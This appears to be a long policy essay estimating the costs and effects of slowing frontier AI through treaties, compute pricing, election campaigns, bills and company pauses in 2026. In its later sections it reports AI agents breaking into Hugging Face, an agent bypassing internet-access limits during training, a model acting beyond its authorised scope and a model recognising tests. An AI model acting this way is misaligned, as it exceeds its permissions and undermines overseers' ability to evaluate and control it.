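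Investors showed some of these worries in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 3% on the next trading day, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%. Other news may have contributed, including a hint from OpenAI that it would delay its stock-market listing. An industry analyst quoted in the report expected no material slowdown, because current models could keep serving customers.

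Kokotajlo thinks the public would lose less by waiting than people might expect, because even if AI stopped improving now, it would transform the economy over 20 years about as much as the internet did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge more downsides, including forgone beneficial uses of AI, the loss of America's lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and financial market losses.

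Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. A campaign that raised the chance of a ten-year delay by one percentage point would add 0.1 expected years of delay. If the campaign cost $20 million, that would be $200 million per expected year. On the bell curve used earlier, though, the extra one-point chance of a ten-year delay would raise the chance of success only about half as much as a certain delay of 0.1 years.

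### Why growing compute wears agreements down

A pause stops capability research but may not stop companies from building data centres. A country that later broke the agreement could therefore catch up faster, leaving its rival less time to notice and respond.

Gan calculates when this makes cooperation collapse. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so at a returns exponent of 0.5, research capacity doubles every year. Each country values a joint pause at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0. Advancing in secret is worth 3.2 if the rival doesn't respond in time, but a country that is caught in time gets only 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors have a 32% chance of catching it in time, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

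As catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep that 32% chance, and faster inspection costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
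| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to either side. If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader, cooperation can last until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, cooperation would never start. Plan A's pause would run for about 60 months.

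These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and on counting a country as the winner once it overtakes the frozen frontier. In the same calibration, a leader that resumed after 36 months would still be first to reach the level of top human experts. If winning meant reaching that level first, the follower wouldn't benefit from cheating.

Gan also assumes that the cheater can use all of its research chips, whereas Plan A's auditors would leave it only the 1.5% they had missed. With an exponent of 0.5, those chips would support about 12% of the usual research. Gan's formula then gives a catch-up time of about 26 months instead of 12, before allowing for compute growth. The extra time is limited because, in the model, the leader's ideas spread without any chips. The Astral Codex Ten post is more optimistic, citing a calculation that the hidden chips would take more than a decade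 to produce runaway AI progress, which is a different endpoint from catching up. That calculation is one reason Plan A's designers want the deal to finish its work within a decade or two.

To guard against compute growth, Plan A would have the two countries destroy the data centres built during the deal if it collapsed, though each would have to trust the other to do so in the middle of a new race. The hardwired pause deals with the problem more directly by stopping the growth of compute that can train models. More efficient training would still weaken the pause, because the remaining chips could do more.

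A higher ceiling also leaves less time to respond. The forum post *AI breakout time* argues that AI already speeds up the development of its successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system will take less time than the fifth before it. On this argument, the draft treaty gives inspectors more time than Plan A does, but it gives up far more useful AI.

### When dearer compute makes AI safer

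Governments could instead make compute more expensive for everyone, for instance through a tax, without any need to inspect what the chips were doing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy compute and split it between performance and safety. The better performer is likelier to win the race, but a disaster costs everyone. With X_p the compute spent on performance and X_s the compute spent on safety:

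performance = B × X_p^β

safety = A × X_s^α × performance^(−θ)

Safety here means the odds that a developer avoids disaster. The exponents α and β are the returns to compute in safety and in performance. The exponent θ describes how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. A and B are constants. When all developers are identical, dearer compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

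θ > α/β

If both exponents are 0.5, θ must exceed 1 for a price rise to make disaster less likely. Suppose a price rise made every developer halve both kinds of spending. At θ = 1.5, each developer's odds of avoiding disaster would rise by about 19%, because the benefit of having weaker systems to make safe would outweigh the lost safety work. At θ = 0.5, the odds would fall by about 16%, because the lost safety work would matter more. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know much less about how safety scales with compute than about how performance does, so nobody can say with confidence which case applies.

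Export controls raise costs for only one side, so this condition doesn't settle their effect. In the model, a developer with a large enough cost advantage can win and still spend heavily on safety, which makes a disaster very unlikely. A small advantage can do harm, because the developer that is behind may cut safety to catch up. It is unclear whether a seven-month lead counts as large or small, because the model does not include calendar time.

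In the plain-language summary *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen doubts that changing prices alone is a promising way to improve safety. Discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably do more.

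## Campaigns and laws to slow frontier AI

A compute tax, treaty or hardwired pause will happen only if governments adopt it, and people on both sides spend money to influence them. In the United States, much of that money goes through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

### The money on each side

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

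Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the total for Public First Action, on the other side, at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Not all of the $80 million could go into elections, because Anthropic gave to a nonprofit in the network on the condition that its gifts not be used for them, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

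AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than a quarter of it went into one Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's frontier AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, using Federal Election Commission records, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for the race. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so Public First's $15 million might have changed little even if Bores had won.

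The general election went no better for either network. Most of the Republicans they backed in the closest races lost, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Election results may understate the money's effect, though. Sledge traces the strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a large fund to punish candidates who favoured regulation. If a legislator drops a bill for fear of such a fund, the spending records don't show it.

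The totals also leave out groups that campaign for slower AI mainly outside elections, so they understate spending on that cause. These groups include PauseAI, which wants a halt to frontier training, ControlAI, which lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. But not all of Public First's $80 million goes towards slowing AI, because companies can meet many of the safeguards it favours without delaying anything.

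### What the laws can hold back

California's SB 1047 could have delayed a model by barring developers from releasing large models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The frontier laws that states have since passed are milder. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as closely related statutes in a field that covers transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. A developer that complies can release whatever it has built, so these laws do not delay AI capabilities by themselves. But an incident report could lead a company to hold back or a legislature to pass a stronger law.

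President Trump's executive order of June 2026 is no stronger. It asks companies to submit their frontier models for government review 30 days before full release, but the review is voluntary (Burg and Worcester 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). A company could also schedule the review alongside its own final tests and lose no time. And the review can delay only the release, which doesn't help if the danger comes from a system the company already uses internally.

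The FRONTIER Act has the most bipartisan support of the federal bills. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, 100 times the draft treaty's upper limit. Most of it resembles the state laws, but it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, for a total of up to 135 days, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

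An order would apply to a particular developer, so if it stopped the leading company alone, the frontier would slow only until a rival caught up. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* also points out that the bill would let the government see much more than it could act on. Developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but an emergency order would require an impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

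A Senate bill, S. 2938, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system unless its developer complied with a new evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. The text on Congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. Anthropic spent nearly $110 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a company that size could pay the minimum fine by spending about 1% more. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for defying an emergency order is higher, up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

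The strongest bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to a summary by Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place and would permanently ban superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

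The bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that on the day Sanders announced his plan, Brockman said OpenAI's new Astra model might qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the ban could cover a model that was already on the market.

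| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Power to hold back a model | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | No set limit |
| SB 53 (California) | Law | None | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Law, in effect from January 2027 | None | None |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law | None | None |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Signed | Voluntary review before release | 30 days, if the company agrees |
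| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | Emergency orders | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| S. 2938 | Introduced in the Senate | No release without compliance | No set limit |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both houses | Pause, then a ban on superintelligence | Until a new agency has rules; permanent for superintelligence |

Every bill in the table that hasn't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, a contested bill would need four Republican senators to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

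Opponents can also stop or weaken state laws with little effort. A frontier AI bill in Utah cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its broader 2024 AI law with one that requires little more than notices, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The privacy group EPIC said the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

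Federal law could further weaken states' power to regulate AI. The *Great American AI Act*, an earlier House draft, would have limited state rules for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding new requirements for transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed letting states keep rules that are stricter than the federal ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Defending the state laws does not slow frontier AI today, but it leaves states free to pass something like SB 1047 later.

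### Four ways to pace American companies

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI without necessarily stopping it. Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they didn't ask anyone to slow down now. More than 1,300 people eventually signed the letter.

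A letter costs almost nothing, and this one did not directly gain any time, but it led policy researchers to work out what pacing frontier AI would involve. Within about a week, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2040*, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four options for domestic rules.

The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government would require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. Auditors would only have to confirm that the chips were serving those customers. Companies could still prepare by generating training data in advance, and they could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The project sees a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

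A law could let some capability development continue by setting minimum shares of compute for other uses. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities. They would also have to stop buying AI-generated training data and stop training on customers' data, or the compute used to serve customers could contribute to capability research.

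Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the project proposes that companies publish the code and results from the safety share unless auditors approve an exception. A company that hid capability research in the safety share would be giving it to its rivals. However, companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it. The project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misuse it.

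Another option is to limit which models companies may use for AI research, for instance to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would inspect what the models were doing. The rule would slow companies most when AI was speeding up research most, so people who doubt that AI will speed up research much should expect it to slow them little. Compute minimums, by contrast, gain most of their time early on, when systems are weaker and the time is less valuable. One reader of the post worried that companies would argue about when training ends, and that capabilities might build up during the nine months without real-world feedback on whether the systems were safe.

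The AI Futures Project's ideal is a limit on risk. Several outside assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's work in the coming months leads to catastrophe, and the government would act on a weighted average of their estimates. A company could go faster if it found safer methods, whereas it would get no credit for them under a compute minimum.

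In the project's example, each of three companies may run a risk of up to about 1% a month, which comes to a combined 30% over a year. The project calls this threshold enormously high and accepts it only because it estimates the risk of a full-speed race at 75%. The risk estimates would also depend on judgment, which makes this option the easiest for a government to abuse and for companies to lobby against.

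All four options depend on auditors whom companies can't turn away. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has had employee-level access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. Readers of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that a company could withdraw such access just as an audit was about to constrain it. Banks can't do this, because the law guarantees their examiners access.

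The project thinks rules that bind only American companies could gain "at most a year or so" before China caught up, much as in Gan's example. A longer delay would need an international agreement.

### Pacing only if the danger appears

The Institute for Progress also discussed the letter, but wants rules that take effect only under specified conditions. The government would decide which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff from that work into serving customers, building new applications or making further automation safer. Under these rules, AI progress could still be much faster than it is today.

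This design could appeal to people who disagree about the danger, since those who expect no runaway progress would expect the rules never to apply. In the meantime, the institute proposes steps that would be worth taking even if the danger proved small. These steps must target serious and irreversible harms without slowing the spread of existing AI, penalising cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

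One of them is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. To match the cost of hiring in the 1,000-researcher illustration through delay alone, each year's budget would have to raise the chance of a one-year pause by 12 to 28 percentage points. That is a large increase, though the center would also do work unrelated to a pause.

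Any threshold needs a reliable test. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Good behaviour under those conditions proves little. A threshold also takes effect only once a model that crosses it exists and could be stolen. The alternative is to limit the pace of development, for example by capping training compute. A cap applies before anything dangerous exists, but it slows safe and dangerous development alike.

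### How long the rules take

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose a pause now with little preparation. A reader replied in a comment on its post that no existing statute allows this. The president's emergency economic powers are a weak basis for a pause because the Supreme Court has recently read them narrowly. The Defense Production Act is meant to increase industrial production, so courts would probably not let the government use it to restrict data centres.

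One commenter estimated that writing a rule under an existing law takes 12 to 24 months, after which one judge could freeze it. The same commenter estimated that passing a new statute, setting up an agency and then writing a rule would take four to six years. The FRONTIER Act allows only 180 days for each of its three main sets of rules. None of the three covers emergency orders, so the Secretary could probably issue those sooner.

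Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened corporate accounting rules, about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed. If Congress passed a pacing law as quickly, starting in January 2027, and the rules took another 180 days, the law would bind companies from about March 2028. By the reader's estimate, it would take effect between late 2030 and 2032. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect coding to be fully automated between 2027 and 2030, and they all want aggressive pacing by then. A law on the first schedule could arrive in time, but one on the second would probably be too late.

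Another reader replied that Congress had passed emergency laws within days after the attacks of September 2001 and during the Covid-19 pandemic. That is a good argument for drafting the bill in advance, because a workable definition of training compute and a list of trained auditors can't be produced overnight, even if a crisis brings the votes that quickly.

### The price of a year won by campaigning

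In the earlier illustration, a $20 million campaign had to raise the chance of a one-year delay by about 3 to 7 percentage points to match the cost of hiring. If it raised the chance by only one point, each expected year of delay would cost $2 billion. An $80 million campaign, the size of Public First Action's fund, would have to raise the chance by 12 to 27 points.

Those figures assume that the law delays AI by a full year once it passes, but an emergency power causes no delay until somebody uses it. Suppose, with invented odds, that a $20 million campaign makes the FRONTIER Act 5 percentage points more likely to pass, and that if it passes, there is a 20% chance that the Secretary halts frontier development for 135 days.

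| What $20 million wins | Rise in the chance of passing | Chance of use | Delay | Price per expected year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year pause law | 1 point | 100% | 1 year | $2 billion |
| One-year pause law | 5 points | 100% | 1 year | $400 million |
| Emergency power | 5 points | 50% | 135 days | $2.2 billion |
| Emergency power | 5 points | 20% | 135 days | $5.4 billion |

If the law had a 20% chance of being used, the campaign would have to raise the bill's chance of passing by 40 to 90 percentage points to be as cheap as hiring. A donor who wants delay should therefore care more about a bill's powers than about its chance of passing. The price also doubles if the law has only a 50% chance of being in place before dangerous systems arrive.

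Opponents' spending raises the cost further because it cancels some of the campaigns' effect, and it also counts toward the total cost to society. The two networks together spent more than $21 million on the New York primary, and the winner's views on AI safety were probably not very different from the loser's.

Public concern about AI makes a campaigner's contribution harder to judge, because some restrictions might now pass without any donor's help. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But public concern doesn't decide what a bill contains, and influencing its contents can cost much less than influencing an election. If $2 million of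 legal drafting raised the chance of an effective one-year pause by one percentage point, it would cost $200 million per expected year of pause, less than hiring costs even in its most favourable case.

Companies and the public would bear other costs. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster economic growth would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in working out the cost of the few that apply to frontier developers.

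### Polarisation and badly made rules

Campaigning can make later laws harder to pass if the issue becomes identified with one party. Trahan may advance her revised FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. A bill with only Democratic support could pass the House but would not have the votes to override a veto.

The super PACs have tried to work with both parties. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found an advertisement praising a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's network supported both men. Advertisements like these don't tie AI policy to either party, but they don't build support for any particular policy either.

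There is good evidence that the issue hasn't split along party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A Republican co-chairs the new AI safety caucus in the House. The Republican who wrote the Utah bill later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 39 points. Opinion could still divide by party once a president and a Congress of different parties are fighting over a bill.

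Campaigns can also produce rules that don't address the danger. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a freeze on new AI data centres, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. The Institute for Progress considers such a broad ban draconian, because it would slow AI research and also deny computing power to medicine and everything else. Safety researchers need chips too, so in the deadline model slower safety research would offset part of the delay. Projects might also move abroad.

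Safety campaigners don't deserve all the blame for this, because much of the anger at data centres comes from worries about electricity bills and jobs that would exist without the campaigners. The institute draws the opposite lesson, that governments should prepare careful rules now because an angry public will otherwise demand crude ones.

### A pause that never ends

A temporary pause could become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 forum essay, estimates a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions will hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

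The essay's historical cases include pauses that ended and pauses that led to lasting restrictions. Biologists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research fairly quickly, and the American government lifted its 2014 pause on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous. But a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a treaty that still bans tests above ground, and many countries' restrictions on human cloning have no foreseeable end. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out.

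The essay gives two reasons to expect an AI pause to turn out like Germany's. If developers have to prove a system is safe before they can resume, they may never be able to, because a system could hide its intentions. And the longer a pause lasts, the more chips and ideas accumulate, so ending it would look riskier every year.

An indefinite pause would also need increasingly intrusive enforcement. The essay notes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years, so even if a global ban on chip production raised chip prices tenfold, they would return to their old level within about a decade. It concludes that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades might take a global police state, which is partly an argument that no pause would last that long.

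Some of the current bills could cause open-ended delays. The Sanders and Casar pause would last until a new agency had written its rules, with no deadline. The data-centre freeze would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that explicitly lifted it, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. A single committee could keep the freeze in place for years by blocking that law.

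Other designs avoid open-ended restrictions. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders expire unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and they must state what the developer has to do to get them lifted. Competition with China would limit a purely American pause, because the government could let companies speed up again once China came close. Open-ended restrictions are a much greater worry under an international agreement, which would remove that pressure.

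The essay also relies on a 2023 judgment about the evidence that has held up poorly. It accepts that a police state would be better than an imminent AI catastrophe, but argues that the case for catastrophe had little support from real systems, and cites how well GPT-4 understood human morality. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. The break-in doesn't prove that catastrophe is near, but it makes the case for a pause harder to dismiss as purely theoretical.

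The chance of a permanent ban also misleadingly lowers the estimated cost per year of delay. Suppose the $400 million campaign wins a one-year pause that has a 10% chance of lasting ten years. The average delay rises to 1.9 years, and the cost per expected year falls from $400 million to about $210 million, because of the outcome that many of the campaign's supporters would least like to see. A donor who wants one year should count no more than one year of any delay, and should treat the chance of a permanent ban as a drawback.

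## Companies that delayed their own models in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some frontier models in 2026, though no law required any AI company to do so. How much time this gained depends on what they delayed. Halting training or research delays more capable systems, but withholding a finished model does not if the company still uses it to build the next one. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, expected companies to withhold models but continue their research, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

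| Month in 2026 | Company | What it delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | Training to prepare models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier training run | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until it trusts its safeguards |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
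| November | Anthropic | Start of training its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | Use of new frontier models in capability research | 14 days per model |

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's delays began after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for another ten days. These pauses probably delayed its next models by a few weeks at most.

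OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run bypassed the limits on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

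Journalists understood this as a halt to all training of those models. But if "with tool-use" limits all three activities, OpenAI could have continued pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text without using tools. The pause would then have delayed the frontier much less than the headlines suggested.

On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said OpenAI did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The decision kept a risky model from the public, but it delayed frontier development only if OpenAI also stopped using the model internally.

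OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

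Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment. He also thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about later ones. If he is right, delay now sets safety research back less than it would have in 2023.

He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. He did not propose halting training. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this let others watch Anthropic without slowing it down.

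On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described steps Anthropic was taking alone. It had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that no security incident prompted the decision. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that Amodei promised to extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January, and that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

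Anthropic's next model may arrive less than six weeks late. Smaller projects are continuing, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*.

The delay also came while the company was speeding up. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives the range of METR's estimate as 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a six-week delay holds back 12 weeks of progress at the old pace. A full year at double speed adds 52 extra weeks, so the delay cancels less than a quarter of that gain.

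The 14-day wait probably matters less. When Anthropic finishes a model that advances the frontier, it must wait 14 days before using the model for capability research, but it can use it for safety work during that time. If each new model made capability research 20% faster, which is an invented figure, the wait would set that research back by about 2.3 days per model. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would set it back by 10 to 15 days per model at the same speedup.

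Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A hundred people are about a sixth of the roughly 600 in technical safety work. At a returns exponent of 0.5, that many extra researchers would raise the field's output by about 8%, or roughly four weeks' work a year. The real gain is probably smaller, because many of them will work on computer security instead of alignment research. At the $300,000 a year used in the earlier illustration, they would cost $30 million a year, though senior staff at a leading AI company probably cost more.

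### What six weeks cost Anthropic

A delay can push a growing company's whole revenue path back, so that it reaches each level of sales later than it would have. The loss over a given period is then roughly

lost revenue = length of the delay in years × rise in the annual revenue rate

A six-week delay costs a fast-growing company a lot of revenue, because at any given time it earns what it would have earned six weeks earlier, while a company with flat sales would lose nothing.

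Anthropic's amended prospectus shows revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $1.38 billion for the same quarter of 2025. Multiplying both by four gives annual rates of $67.8 billion and $5.5 billion, a rise of about $62 billion. Delaying that growth by six weeks, or about 11.5% of a year, would have cost about $7.2 billion in revenue over that year.

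Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter. If it keeps rising by that amount each quarter, delaying the growth by six weeks would cost about $10 billion over the coming year. If the quarterly rise halves, the delay would cost about $5 billion.

These figures are closer to an upper bound than a best guess. Anthropic can win new customers with the models it already has, and it announced two improved ones, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. If only a third of its growth depended on the delayed model, the $7.2 billion would fall to $2.4 billion. Lost profit would also be smaller than lost revenue, since serving fewer customers takes less compute. However, the formula assumes that Anthropic keeps its place among its rivals. If customers leave during the delay and never return, the loss could be larger than these figures.

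The stock market is little help in judging the cost. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Investors had also known about the delay for a month, because Anthropic had disclosed it in its October prospectus.

Even if the frontier had been delayed by the full six weeks, $7.2 billion would come to about $62 billion per year of delay, compared with $300 million to $1.7 billion for an extra year of safety research in the earlier illustration. Anthropic's shareholders would bear the cost of the delay.

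### Why rivals undo part of the gain

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a small gap means the delay hurts Anthropic's competitive position, and it also limits how much one company can slow the frontier by delaying its own model.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research during a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

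The main quantity in the model is the value of a month, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole takeoff period). An extra month gives safety research time to make every later stage less dangerous, but it also prolongs exposure to systems that already exist. With half of all compute going to capability research, the safety research lowers the cumulative hazard by about 10.8% and the exposure raises it by about 2.6%, for a net value of 8.3% a month after rounding. If safety research made no progress, a month of delay would only raise the hazard.

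A racing lab slows down only if the value of a month, V, satisfies

V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is how much a month's head start helps (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (one half). N multiplies the discount rate because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

With three labs, the right-hand side is about 8.3%, and 7.5 percentage points of that come from the contest for the prize. Under a rule that binds every lab, no lab can gain on the others by speeding up, and the labs together bear all the danger to their stakes. They should then accept any month of delay worth more than 0.25%.

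| Who slows down | Compute spent on capability research | First lab finishes takeoff after | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | About 20 months | 57% |
| All three, by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| All three, with no limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

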